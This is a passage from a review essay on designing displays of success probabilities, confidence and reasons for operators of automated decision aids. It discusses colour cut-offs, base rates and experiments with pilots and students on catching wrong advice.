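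| Colour band | Yellow | Visible at a glance across many plans | A big difference at each cut-off and none within a band |
| Range | "50–70%" | Shows how rough the estimate is | Two plans with overlapping ranges are equally good |
| Trend | "60%, down from 75% five minutes ago" | Shows whether waiting is costly | Random variation looks like a real change |

The colour bands in Ho and colleagues' slides show the problem with cut-offs:

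| Chance of landing on the first attempt | Grade | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | Excellent | Blue |
| 76–89% | Good | Green |
| 56–75% | Fair | Yellow |
| 41–55% | Poor | Orange |
| 40% or less | Unacceptable | Red |

A runway with a 55% chance of success is labelled poor and coloured orange, while one with 56% is labelled fair and coloured yellow. The planner's estimates were not nearly accurate enough for a one-point difference to be meaningful. Runways at 56% and 75% look the same, although the difference would matter to most pilots. On a live display, a runway whose estimate wavered between 55% and 56% as wind reports came in would keep changing colour, and a pilot might think that conditions were changing.

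The slides used the same colours for airport facilities, but with different meanings. An orange rating for aircraft repairs meant a 25% chance that the airport could do the repairs, whereas orange for a landing meant 41–55%. A pilot who compared the two ratings by colour would treat these different chances as equal.

A colour cut-off is most useful at the point where the right decision changes. If acting loses 10 points and a bad outcome loses 100, acting is worthwhile only when it raises the probability of success by more than 10 percentage points, so the display should base the colour on that increase and not on the plan's raw success probability. Printing the number beside the colour shows the operator how close a plan is to the cut-off. The designer can also stop the colour from flickering near the cut-off by changing it only once the estimate is a few points past, although this delays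 the response to a real change.

Verbal labels also have cut-offs, but the operator can't see them. In the experiment in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), a decision aid displayed its confidence as "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". The researchers chose words because they are easier to interpret than numbers, but still had to teach participants that "highly" meant 90% and "somewhat" meant 60%. Without that training, one person might take "somewhat confident" as encouragement and another as a warning.

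Operators can easily misread ranges when they compare plans. Suppose one runway has a 50–70% chance of success, depending on the wind, and another has 45–65%. The ranges mostly overlap, but the first runway may be five points better in every wind. To show uncertainty in such a comparison, a designer should give the range of the difference between the plans' chances of success.

Showing how the success probability has changed helps the operator decide whether to wait. A fall from 75% to 60% over five minutes suggests acting now, while a rise from 45% to 60% over the same period suggests that waiting may help. But an estimate of 60% from 1,000 simulated runs can move by about three points through chance alone, so the display shouldn't present a change of that size as a trend.

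### The chance of what?

A percentage can also describe how often a system detects threats when the operator needs to know how likely an alarm is to be real. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) gives the example of an airport scanner that sounds an alarm for 95% of bags containing a threat and stays silent for 95% of harmless bags. If 1% of bags contain a threat, only 16% of alarms are real. Counting bags makes this easier to follow. Of 10,000 bags, 100 contain a threat, and the scanner sounds an alarm for 95 of them. It also sounds an alarm for 495 of the 9,900 harmless bags. That makes 590 alarms, of which 95 are real.

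An officer deciding whether to open a bag needs the 16%, because that is the chance that ignoring the alarm lets a threat through. The 95% is useful to someone choosing which scanner to buy.

Du and colleagues tested whether this choice of figure affects how people work. Sixty students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle centred while also looking out for people in photographs from drones. An automated detector called out "Danger" when it recognised a person. Participants could switch screens to check the photographs, but then they couldn't see the circle and tended to lose points for tracking. Everyone completed 50 rounds with a less reliable detector and 50 with a more reliable one. The three groups differed only in what they learned about the detectors:

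| Figures shown | Less reliable detector | More reliable detector | Silences accepted without checking | Average score per round, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all its judgements that were correct | 74% | 90% | 47%, then 80% | 10.6, then 12.2 |
| Share of alarms that were real; share of silences that were safe | 54%; 92% | 78%; 97% | 84%, then 91% | 11.0, then 12.2 |
| Share of threats detected; share of safe scenes left silent | 87%; 69% | 93%; 89% | 38%, then 60% | 9.9, then 11.4 |

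(In the last two columns, the results for the less reliable detector come first, though half the participants used the detectors in the other order.)

The group that saw detection rates did worst. They kept leaving the tracking task to check photographs when the detector was silent, although it was nearly always right in those cases. The other two groups had similar total scores. The figures made no significant difference to trust or to how accurately people spotted threats, so the benefit came entirely from better use of their time.

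Du and colleagues argue that when 92% of silences are safe, the ideal is to accept about 92% of them without checking. Matching the rates is no better here than it was for the operator who accepted four recommendations in five at random, because if nothing distinguishes one silence from another, checking is worth the time either in every case or in none. The scores are therefore better evidence than the match between the percentages.

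*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) later compared the useful kind of figure with a frequency format and with no figures. People who received figures adapted to the detector only slightly faster than those who did not. All participants got feedback after every round, so they could learn the detector's record by using it. Operators of emergency systems rarely get that much practice, so they may depend more on what the display shows.

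### When a confidence figure helps

Most experiments in this area vary the system's confidence that its advice is correct, and few vary a plan's chance of success. Results from the confidence experiments apply only indirectly to success probabilities, but they show how people respond to a low number.

*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) reports the clearest benefit. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network helping them to detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the system's overall reliability, while the other half also saw its continually updated confidence.

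Pilots who saw the system's current confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the system's accuracy more precisely. However, a common strategy was to reject all low-confidence advice, including advice that was right.

This strategy worked in that experiment because low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, compared with 60% in the 2024 experiment. In the 2024 experiment, 131 students each chose between two uncrewed vehicles for 200 missions, with advice from a recommender that was right 75% of the time. About half of the students saw the recommender's confidence, but they were no more accurate, no faster and no more trusting overall than the others.

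Participants did pay attention to the recommender's confidence, though. When the recommender was only "somewhat" confident, their correct rejection rate rose, but their hit rate fell and they took longer to decide, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The experiment also varied how much of the recommender's reasoning participants saw, and showing confidence brought no overall benefit in either version.

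*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* suggests that the difference between 25% and 60% could explain the conflicting results. The following calculation applies the two experiments' accuracy rates to 100 high-confidence and 100 low-confidence recommendations. It assumes only two options, so rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right one. It also includes an operator who can check a case personally and get it right 80% of the time, an invented figure.

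| How the operator decides | Good decisions of 200, icing experiment's rates | Good decisions of 200, vehicle experiment's rates |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 114 | 150 |
| Rejects all low-confidence advice | 164 | 130 |
| Checks every case personally | 160 | 160 |
| Accepts high-confidence advice and checks the rest | 169 | 170 |

Rejecting all low-confidence advice is much better than accepting everything at the icing experiment's rates, but worse at the other experiment's rates, where it discards 60 correct recommendations to avoid 40 wrong ones. Checking only the low-confidence cases works well at either set of rates and takes half as much effort as checking every case.

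The icing result may also make the display look more useful than it is. If advice on a choice between two options is right only a quarter of the time, the opposite advice would be right three-quarters of the time. A designer who knew this from testing should correct the system or have it withhold the advice, instead of leaving pilots to realize they should reject it.

When there are more than two options, rejecting low-confidence advice is even less attractive, because the operator's replacement may also be wrong.

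### When people already lean the wrong way

Confidence figures are less useful when the system is nearly always right. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, asked people whether images of random blue and orange dots contained more blue or more orange. The split was 52 to 48, which was hard to judge by eye. An aid that was right 93% of the time gave its answer first. In one experiment it added a rating of the strength of its evidence, such as "Orange 2.14", and in another, with different participants, it gave only the colour.

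The measure d′ describes how well someone tells two things apart, where 0 is guessing and 5 is nearly perfect. The aid raised d′ by 0.48 with the rating and by 0.55 without it, a negligible difference. In a repeat of the version with ratings that added points for correct answers, the gain was 0.58.

In all three experiments, people were right in about 84–85% of cases alone and 90% with the aid. They would have reached 93% by copying the aid every time, and about 96% by combining its rating with their own impression in the best possible way, so the rating contained useful information.

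The rating was hard to use, however, because participants knew that a higher rating meant the aid was more likely to be right, but not how much more likely. Given how the researchers generated the ratings, 0.5 meant an 82% chance of being right, 1 meant 95% and 2.14 meant 99.8%. Only about one rating in seven was below 0.5, where an average participant's unaided judgement was as good as the aid's, so the rating was usually a reason to accept the aid's judgement rather than second-guess it.

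A 2019 follow-up by the same researchers, *No effect of cue format on automation dependence*, makes it less likely that the unfamiliar scale is to blame. It compared the raw value, a likelihood ratio (such as 39:1), a confidence rating, a verbal expression of confidence, and words combined with a visual scale. People performed about equally well with all of them, but still fell well short of what the aid made possible. Better formatting alone is unlikely to persuade people to give a highly reliable system the weight it deserves.

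A study of ship navigation also had a negative result. In *When Transparency Fails*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2022) used a simple simulation in which a highly reliable aid recommended how to avoid other vessels. Following its advice kept ships further apart. Sometimes the aid also showed a confidence figure, which reflected how difficult the situation was. Showing this figure did not make people follow the advice more often or manoeuvre more safely.

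Part of the reason may be that a situation that is hard for the aid can be just as hard for the navigator, who then gains nothing by taking over. Reporting low confidence is most useful when the operator has a source of information the system lacks, such as a view out of the window, a second gauge or a phone call to someone on site. Designers should therefore measure how well operators do on their own when the system's confidence is low.

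### Telling a busy operator where to look

Showing the system's confidence has helped more in experiments where people also had another task. *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) compared on/off alarms with graded alarms that also indicated how likely a real problem was. With graded alarms, people trusted the system more, followed its alarms more often, and did better at both the alarm task and their other task.

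Some participants could also check alarms against the raw data. This improved their handling of both on-off and graded alarms, but their other work suffered only with on-off alarms. Participants did best when they had graded alarms and could check them, as the calculation for checking doubtful cases would suggest.

It is less clear how many grades an alarm should have. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk) compared an on-off alarm with three-stage and four-stage versions, and later papers have cited the experiment both for and against a benefit from grading. A practical starting point is one grade for each response the operator can make. If the operator can ignore an alarm, check it or act at once, that means three grades, and any more would only give the operator more to remember.

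A confidence display also takes attention away from other things. In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues had 34 people in a driving simulator search for targets on a tablet while the car drove itself through fog. One group had no confidence display, and the other saw an animated heartbeat with a number. The heartbeat rose steadily from 50 beats per minute in clear air to 140 in thick fog, where the car's sensors would be least reliable, and the screen flashed red at each increase. Near the end, the automation failed and drivers had seven seconds to take over before a collision.

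Drivers with the heartbeat adjusted their trust and their gaze to the car's uncertainty, knew more about what was happening around them, and took over more safely. They also reported a higher workload and did worse at the search task. A safer takeover is worth losing some time on a tablet, but a similar loss might be unacceptable for an operator whose other task is flying a second aircraft.

In a doctoral thesis on the same research, Kunze points out that drivers who are doing something else can easily miss a display they have to look at directly. The red flash helped drivers notice the display, but a designer can only use such a signal for changes that matter, or operators will learn to ignore it.

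A more recent study shows that a colour meant to alert operators can calm them instead. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) had 24 people supervise three to nine simulated driverless cars by video. The participants could assign a remote driver to any car that seemed stuck. Each video had a coloured border, a timer that ran while the car was stationary, and a text message explaining the stop. The border turned from green to amber after a car had been still for ten seconds. The researchers expected this to help people notice cars in trouble, and tested it by leaving out the amber warning for one long stop in each session.

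People called for help less often with the amber warning than without it. The warning reduced needless interventions when the car was merely waiting for a passenger, but it also reduced interventions in situations designed to prompt them, such as when the car didn't move after the lights changed.

Bogg and Birrell attribute this to an urge to do something about a stationary car, which amber eased by suggesting that the car was aware of its situation. A simpler explanation is that they had told participants amber meant the car had stopped but the stop was expected to be temporary, which is a reason to wait, and green meant the car was moving. Without the warning, people saw a green border around a car that had plainly been standing still for some time, and they may have concluded that the system had failed.

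The amber border also appeared after a fixed delay, so it didn't show whether a car was stuck or waiting. The text messages were much more specific and had a stronger effect. Participants helped 92% of the time when a car requested help and left it alone 94% of the time when it didn't.

Bogg and Birrell suggest showing a confirmation when a car is performing as expected and no message when it is unsure. This could reduce needless calls, but an operator can't tell a deliberately withheld message from a broken connection. A separate "unsure" message that gives the reason for the stop would avoid this problem.

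### Choosing what to put on the screen

The designer's main decision is which probabilities to show. One is enough if the outcome of doing nothing is obvious and there is no other plan, as with an aircraft about to hit the ground, but then the operator rarely has time to read it. In most other cases the operator needs the chance of a good outcome with the plan, without it, and with the next-best plan if that is still available. Showing only the gain from acting would save space, but if the plan raises the chance from 10% to 60%, the operator can't tell from "a gain of 50 points" that it still has a 40% chance of failing, which they need to prepare for.

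Exact numbers suit an operator who has a few minutes to compare plans, while colours are better for someone who watches many cases and must decide where to look first, provided that the operator should respond differently to each colour. The two work well together when colour draws attention to a case and the numbers appear once the operator opens it. A range is worth the extra space if the operator could narrow it, for example by asking for a new weather report.

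The display should include a confidence figure for the advice only if test records show that high-confidence advice is right much more often than low-confidence advice. It should then also tell the operator what to do when the figure is low. If low-confidence advice is still right 60% of the time, "check the tank gauge" is a better message than "low confidence", which encourages operators to reject the advice. If operators cannot check the advice, the figure will mostly make them hesitate.

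The probabilities should all refer to the same event. An operator who reads that a plan has a 98% chance of success and that inaction has a 70% chance of an overflow has to convert one of them before comparing. For the tank whose level is rising fast, the display could read:

| By 14:10 | Chance of overflow | Chance of production stoppage |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | 70% | 0%, unless the tank overflows |
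| Shut the inlet valve (recommended) | 2% | 100% |
| Open the drain | 12% | 30% |

An operator with a minute to spare can review the benefits and drawbacks of each choice. If the operator has only ten seconds to object before the valve shuts, a shorter message can still compare the action with doing nothing: "Shutting valve. Overflow risk: 2% if shut, 70% if open."

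## Whether reasons and probabilities help operators tell good plans from bad ones

Reasons usually lead people to accept more of a system's right advice, but there is much less evidence that they help people reject its wrong advice. By contrast, NASA's pilots used success probabilities mainly to decide which recommendations needed checking. Most of the evidence on how people respond to wrong advice comes from experiments with students, because the experiments with pilots included little or no wrong advice.

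### When pilots knew more than the planner

In NASA's 2014 study, the 12 pilots sometimes had good reason to disagree with the planner. Ho and colleagues gave each pilot six scenarios, two with each form of the message, and asked them to rank the possible airports. In three of the scenarios, including the medical emergency, the planner lacked facts that the pilots had.

The table shows how closely the pilots' rankings matched the planner's ranking and a combined ranking built from all the pilots' answers. A correlation of 1 means two rankings are in the same order, and 0 means they have no relation.

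| | Baseline | Value (adds the percentage) | Logic (adds the reasons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the planner when it had all the facts | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Match with the planner when it lacked some facts | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| Match with the combined ranking when the planner had all the facts | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Match with the combined ranking when the planner lacked some facts | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.48 |

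In the second row, the planner lacked relevant facts, so a well-informed pilot would often have disagreed with it. Pilots who saw only the percentage did disagree, but those who saw the reasons matched the planner about twice as closely as at Baseline, which is worrying. Ho and colleagues suggest that the reasons may have been too convincing. The last row fits this suggestion, because the pilots' rankings would become less alike if the reasons swayed some of them and not others.

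However, the change was not statistically significant, and each figure is based on only about a dozen rankings. Different pilots saw different scenarios with each form, so a few unusual cases could have produced the increase. Pilots also said they weighed the extra facts differently from one another, which would make their rankings differ even without over-trust.

Pilots who agreed with the planner may have been right to do so. A severe crosswind is just as dangerous with a sick passenger on board, and a pilot who noticed it only because the planner gave its reasons might have been right to move that airport down the list. The researchers would have needed a correct ranking from outside experts to tell over-trust from better judgement, but their combined ranking came from the participants.

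Even the improvement in the first row is hard to interpret. Ho and colleagues shuffled the list of airports to hide the planner's order, but any pilot who saw the percentages could recover that order by sorting the airports by percentage. The pilots also graded each airport's safety, and their grades matched the planner's significantly better with Logic than with Baseline. The Logic form showed the planner's grades, so some of this agreement may have come from copying.

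Trust rose with each addition to the message, though only the difference between Baseline and Logic was significant. All 12 pilots preferred Logic. One said it "helped me catch something that I would have otherwise missed", but the study did not count how often this happened.

### What pilots stopped checking

Sadler and colleagues' 2016 study recorded whether pilots opened the weather report or approach chart behind a recommendation before they decided. Each of the 12 pilots found landing sites for 36 flights under time pressure. At Baseline, when the message included no percentage, they checked at least one of these sources for 62–65% of flights. Adding a percentage lowered this to 28–34% for low-risk flights and 41–44% for high-risk ones. Adding the reasons made almost no further difference.

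The log also showed whether pilots had looked into any other airport:

| Flights for which pilots looked at alternatives | Baseline | Value | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk (best option 80–100% likely to succeed) | 74% | 38% | 37% |
| High-risk (best option 40–65% likely to succeed) | 73% | 76% | 78% |

At Baseline, pilots searched as much on low-risk flights as on riskier ones, so they apparently could not tell which flights the planner rated as risky. When shown the percentage, they searched half as much on the low-risk flights and kept searching on the others. This is a sensible way to divide scarce time, provided the percentages are right.

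Skipping the check is less sensible if the planner makes a dangerous runway look safe, for example because a weather report is out of date. The inflated percentage then discourages pilots from making the check that might reveal the error. If this happened on 20 flights, all displayed as low-risk, pilots checking at the rates in the experiment would open the weather report or chart for about 12 of them at Baseline but only about six with the percentage.

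Pilots who searched for alternatives on high-risk flights could not find a runway that the planner rated as less risky, because it had already found the lowest-risk one. Sadler and colleagues infer that pilots believed the risk estimate but did not believe that the planner had found the best airport. The reasons described the recommended runway but gave little information about why the others were worse. In an interview afterwards, one pilot suggested a better way for the planner to decide, which was effectively the method it already used. Showing the next-best airports with their percentages might have let pilots see whether there was a better option without searching for one.

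According to the paper's abstract, pilots accepted more recommendations as transparency increased, but the effect was not statistically significant. Acceptance was high throughout, at 79–95% for low-risk flights and 73–86% for high-risk ones. For high-risk flights, six of the 12 pilots accepted every recommendation when they saw the percentage alone, but only two did when they also saw the reasons. These numbers are too small to show that reasons made pilots more critical, but they don't support the abstract's claim.

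Every recommendation was the best available by the planner's own measure. A pilot who accepted all 36 without reading them would have had a perfect score, so the study could not measure how often pilots correctly reject bad recommendations. It shows that percentages change how much pilots check, but it cannot show whether the pilots' trust was better calibrated.

### Reasons and confidence, varied separately

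In the 2024 University of Western Australia experiment, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles using advice that was sometimes wrong. The experiment varied the reasons independently of the confidence label.

The students had to weigh each vehicle's travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery, then adjust these for conditions such as rain along the route. In the version with few reasons, they saw how much weight the recommender gave each factor. In the version with full reasons, they also saw a graph of the recommender's scores for both vehicles and every condition it had added or subtracted. When the recommender was wrong, it had left out a condition or miscalculated its effect, and students could see this in the graph. If it had left out rain, for example, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not in the graph.

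The first two columns of figures come from *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*. The last column is calculated from them, given that 75 of every 100 recommendations were right.

| What students saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Good decisions of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few reasons, no confidence label | 85% | 72% | 82 |
| Few reasons, confidence label | 87% | 72% | 83 |
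| Full reasons, no confidence label | 91% | 73% | 87 |
| Full reasons, confidence label | 91% | 73% | 87 |

Giving students full reasons led to about four more good decisions in every 100, and nearly all of the gain came from accepting correct advice. Students also decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the recommender more.

The reasons made students better at telling good advice from bad, but also more inclined to agree. For wrong advice, the two effects roughly cancelled out, so students accepted about as much of it as before. If the reasons had only made them more agreeable, students would have accepted more of it. This display improved overall accuracy, but it would not help a designer who wants fewer bad plans to go through.

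In 20 practice missions without the recommender, students were right about 83% of the time, roughly as often as they later were with advice and few reasons. The comparison is rough because they were still learning the task during practice, but it suggests that advice they could not easily check helped them very little. With the full reasons, they did better than they had alone and better than the recommender.

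The researchers had hoped that reasons and confidence would work together, with "somewhat confident" prompting students to study the graph, but they found no sign of this. Even with the full reasons, students rejected 75% of wrong advice when the recommender was somewhat confident and 67% when it was highly confident. They accepted the remaining third of the highly confident wrong advice although the graph contained the evidence against it. The 67% is a rough figure because each student saw only five cases of highly confident wrong advice in every 100 missions.

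### Why visible mistakes go through

One explanation is that people look less closely at advice that is usually right. The same group had tested this in an earlier experiment, *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), in which 193 participants completed 120 missions with a recommender that worked properly in either 65% or 90% of them. Everyone saw the scores the recommender had calculated, and half also saw how it had calculated them. Participants had to judge whether this information was accurate as well as choose a vehicle, so they could not succeed just by agreeing.

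When the advice was right, people accepted it and also judged the information correctly 94% of the time if they saw the calculation, compared with 88% if they didn't. The calculation helped most with the less reliable recommender, whose correct advice people otherwise tended to doubt. It also reduced the time taken for correct decisions from 18 seconds to 13.5. Showing more information can therefore save time if it replaces mental work.

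When the more reliable recommender gave wrong advice, participants rejected 67% of it if they saw only the scores and 65% if they also saw the calculation. With the less reliable recommender, those who saw the calculation rejected 76% of the wrong advice. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people examined the calculation less when errors were rare. They could not confirm this because they did not track where participants looked, and people may have looked at the graph but missed the error.

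If operators don't look at the evidence, the display has to draw their attention to it at the right moment. If they look but don't understand it, the display has to make the mistake easier to see, for instance by listing the conditions the system left out so that operators don't have to notice a missing symbol.

Reminding people to check the display may not be enough to improve their accuracy. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), the computer showed some participants a prompt to take their time and check carefully whenever their trust seemed inappropriate. The prompts did not improve accuracy or make the reasons more useful. The reasons on their own again improved accuracy, speed, workload and trust.

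### Leaving out the recommendation

If a recommendation discourages people from examining the evidence, showing them the evidence and letting them decide might be better. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested this idea on 142 students in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025). One group saw only the map and the basic figures, a second also saw the system's calculated scores, and a third saw the calculation behind the scores. Every student did 60 missions with a recommendation, which was right 82.5% of the time, and 60 without one.

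The extra information seemed to help more when students also received a recommendation, contrary to what the researchers expected. With a recommendation, students who had the extra information chose the right vehicle in 91% of missions, significantly more often than those without it. Without a recommendation, students who had the extra information were right in 86% of missions, no better than those without it.

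This makes it less likely that the reasons in these experiments helped only by saving people arithmetic. The scores and calculations were just as available without a recommendation, but had no measurable benefit in that case. Perhaps a recommendation gives people a specific claim to test, whereas with only the graph they have to work out what to look for.

However, the evidence for this difference is weak. The benefit was significant in only one condition, and a direct test found no significant difference between the two benefits. The extra information might help a little in both conditions. The safest conclusion is that the experiment does not support removing recommendations, since students decided more accurately and faster with them.

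Recommendations may have slightly reduced students' scrutiny of the system's information. Students correctly judged whether it was accurate in 94% of missions without a recommendation and 93% of missions with one. The difference was statistically significant but too small to matter much to a designer. The experiment also asked students for this judgement after every mission, which gave them a reason to examine the information. Operators might not have that reason at work.

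### Explanations that increased over-reliance

Other experiments have found that more explanation makes people worse at rejecting wrong advice. Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) also had participants manage uncrewed vehicles. According to the summary in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, greater transparency made participants more biased towards the advice, less likely to reject wrong advice and less able to tell right advice from wrong. Shayne Loft of the Western Australian group was one of the researchers, so the conflicting results do not come from rival laboratories.

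The design of the displays may explain part of it. The Western Australian group used icons and simple graphs in its later experiments, while other researchers have often used text or more complex pictures. Gegoff and colleagues give this as a likely reason their participants decided faster. The format could also affect accuracy, since an error is easier to spot in three small graphs than in a paragraph, but none of these experiments compared the same reasons in both formats.

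The amount of detail may also matter, because adding true information to an explanation can undo its benefit. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias*, had people guide a convoy with help from a route planner that was right about two-thirds of the time. People who saw the planner's reasons performed better and were less likely to accept wrong suggestions than people who saw none. Another group saw more detailed reasons, and they performed worse and over-relied on the planner more than the group that saw the simpler reasons.

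How people get the reasons also seems to matter. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, had 57 people audit 20 alerts from software that detects cyberattacks on drones. The software was right about 14 alerts and wrong about six. One group saw only its verdicts. A second could explore explanations on a dashboard, including which measurements had influenced a verdict and what would have changed it. A third could ask a language model for the same kinds of explanation.

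| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that agreed with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Kept a correct first judgement when the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Both kinds of explanation improved accuracy, but mostly only to the 70% that people would have reached by accepting every verdict from the software. The explanations also led people to abandon their own correct judgements, most often in the group that talked to the language model. That group made slightly fewer correct decisions than the dashboard group but rated its explanations slightly more useful.

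Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer is easier to accept without checking the underlying measurements. The result fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the two interfaces also differed in how much raw data they showed. The last row of the table also rests on few cases, at most six per person, because it counts only alerts on which the software was wrong and the participant had at first been right. The participants knew about AI or machine learning but were not professional drone operators, who might have stuck to their first judgement more firmly.

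This is probably the most important of the contrary results for a protective system. The operator's own knowledge is most valuable when the system is wrong, as with the medical emergency in NASA's scenario. If an explanation persuades operators to discard that knowledge, it removes the main benefit of having a person in charge.

### When reading the reasons costs too much

Reasons can also interfere with the rest of an operator's work. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026), 24 US Army aviators did four tasks at once, including keeping a moving circle on target and managing fuel tanks. When a model estimated that the workload was too high or too low, an automated assistant could take over a task or hand one back. Only some displays explained the assistant's state and reasons. In some sessions the aviator had to agree to each change, and in others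 the assistant made changes on its own.

Compared with the plainer display, the explanations increased the aviators' workload and made them less efficient at handling several tasks at once. The aviators also understood the situation less well and were worse at anticipating what would happen next. The explanations did not significantly increase trust, but asking the aviators for consent did, and it also improved their understanding of the situation. Vogl and colleagues recommend a plain display by default, with explanations on request or in selected phases of flight.

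This seems to contradict the ship-navigation experiment by van de Merwe and colleagues, in which more transparency improved professional navigators' awareness without adding to their workload. But the navigators only had to interpret the display, while the aviators had four other tasks to do as well, so reading about the assistant took their attention away from the things it was meant to help with.

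Reasons can help even when people have a second task. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites an experiment by Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft (2023) in which some participants had other work to do while they chose vehicles. Reasons still made their decisions more accurate without slowing them down or adding to their workload, though they also made them more inclined to agree with the recommendation. Those participants were deciding whether to accept a specific recommendation, so the reasons were useful to them. The army aviators often had little to decide, particularly when the assistant took over a task without asking.

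The army study was designed to measure workload, awareness and trust, and did not test whether aviators could tell a useful intervention from a needless one. It is therefore good evidence of how much attention an explanation takes, but provides little evidence on whether reasons help people spot a bad plan.

### Whether it helps to state the aim

Almost all of these experiments told every participant the same thing about the system's purpose and varied the additional information they gave. The Western Australian students always knew that the recommender was meant to find the best vehicle and how it weighed speed, fuel and discovery. NASA's pilots also knew what the planner was rating. The results therefore show what reasons add when operators already know the system's aim, but not what happens when they are unsure of it.

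*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) comes closest to testing stated intent. In the first of its two experiments, 72 students steered a ship to avoid collisions, with help from an aid that recommended turning left or right. The rules of the sea generally favour turning right to pass behind the other ship. An earlier version of the aid considered only safety and efficiency, and people often rejected its advice to turn left. The new version gave weight to the rules, and students learned this from the instructions before they started.

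Students followed more of the correct advice to turn than in the earlier experiment (72% compared with 66%) and less of the wrong advice (68% compared with 85%). If explaining the aid's criteria caused both changes, this would be the clearest case here of an explanation that helped people accept good plans and reject bad ones. That is plausible, because students who know that the aid takes the rules into account no longer have to treat every left turn as a possible oversight and can concentrate on whether the particular turn is safe.

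Several things weaken this evidence. It compares two experiments with different participants, and both the aid and the instructions had changed between them. Each student saw only four pieces of wrong advice. The paper also gives two figures, 48% and 63%, for how often people in the earlier experiment followed advice to turn left. Students in the new experiment followed it 61% of the time, which is a clear gain only if the 48% figure is correct. And students still followed wrong advice nearly as often as right advice, so most of them could not tell the two apart.

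In the second experiment, with 56 students, confidence figures had no effect. All participants knew the aid's criteria, and they followed 75% of its right advice and 57% of its wrong advice. Pharmer and colleagues conclude that explaining a simple feature of the algorithm beforehand was more useful than adding a confidence figure to each recommendation. That is plausible, but only the confidence figures had a proper control group.

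Reasons and expected outcomes are also hard to separate. In the 2024 experiment, the graph showed both why the recommender preferred a vehicle, which the researchers count as reasoning, and how the vehicle would perform on the mission, which they count as a projected outcome. Students always saw the two together. The 2025 experiment comes closer to separating them, because one group saw only the scores and another also saw how each condition had changed them. The groups were about equally accurate, but the group that saw the changes trusted the system more and was faster, taking 15.7 seconds per correct decision compared with 19.9 for the other group.

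Those scores predicted travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery, not the chance that the mission would succeed. Of the experiments that varied reasons, only NASA's showed people a success probability. No experiment here tested the stated aim, the reasons and the chance of success separately on operators who sometimes received wrong advice.

### What the reviews conclude

The reviews are more favourable to transparency than the individual experiments might suggest. Pharmer and colleagues report that a systematic review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) and an earlier review by Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft (2020) both concluded that transparency generally helps people work with automation. A meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) found that transparency made people more accurate, faster and more aware of the situation, and also made them depend more on the automation.

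The size of the benefit is less clear. Pharmer and colleagues describe the meta-analysis as finding a large effect on accuracy in one passage and a small to medium effect in another. The meta-analysis also groups very different things together as transparency, including raw data, confidence ratings and instructions about how an algorithm works. The average effect can be positive even if some of these don't help, just as confidence figures didn't help the ship-navigation students.

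Overall accuracy can also improve while operators accept more bad plans, as in the earlier example of a persuasive display that made a doubtful operator more accepting. Reviewers who looked only at accuracy would consider that display a success.

The reviews and the contrary results may be compatible because, in most experiments, right advice is much more common than wrong advice. Accuracy then depends mainly on how much of the right advice people accept, and giving reasons leads them to accept more of it. The reviews therefore support giving reasons to operators who tend to reject good plans, but they offer much weaker support for relying on operators to catch the system's mistakes.

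Trust ratings are a poor guide to what people do. In a second meta-analysis, Patton and Wickens (2024) looked at experiments that had measured both trust in automation and actual dependence on it. Pharmer and colleagues report that Patton and Wickens found no significant correlation between the two across individuals. Differences in reliability also affected trust more than twice as strongly as they affected dependence. Pharmer and colleagues themselves found stronger correlations, between 0.45 and 0.67, but even these leave more than half of the variation in people's behaviour unexplained.

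The pilots in NASA's 2016 study fit this pattern. The reasons raised their trust but did not significantly change which recommendations they accepted. A designer who measured only trust would have concluded that the reasons affected decisions.

### Students and professionals

All the hit and correct rejection rates in this research come from students and other volunteers. These rates are useful because the experimenters knew which advice was wrong and could repeat the task hundreds of times. But most participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, which operators of emergency systems rarely do.

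Professional pilots can check a stated reason against knowledge that students lack. A pilot may know that an airport's weather changes quickly, or that a particular kind of approach is difficult in a certain aircraft. A student who reads "the landing crosswind is too high" can only accept it, but a pilot can compare it with the aircraft's limits and with personal experience. Reasons could therefore be more valuable to professionals than the student experiments suggest.

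Professional experience can also interfere with operators' judgment of plans. In NASA's 2014 study, several pilots ignored the grading scale provided and judged airports by whether they felt able to land there. They tended to rate the airports as safer than the planner did. Pilots who trust their own ability may see a crosswind warning as a challenge they can handle, much as crews in the earlier simulator trial chose the long runway at Colorado Springs.

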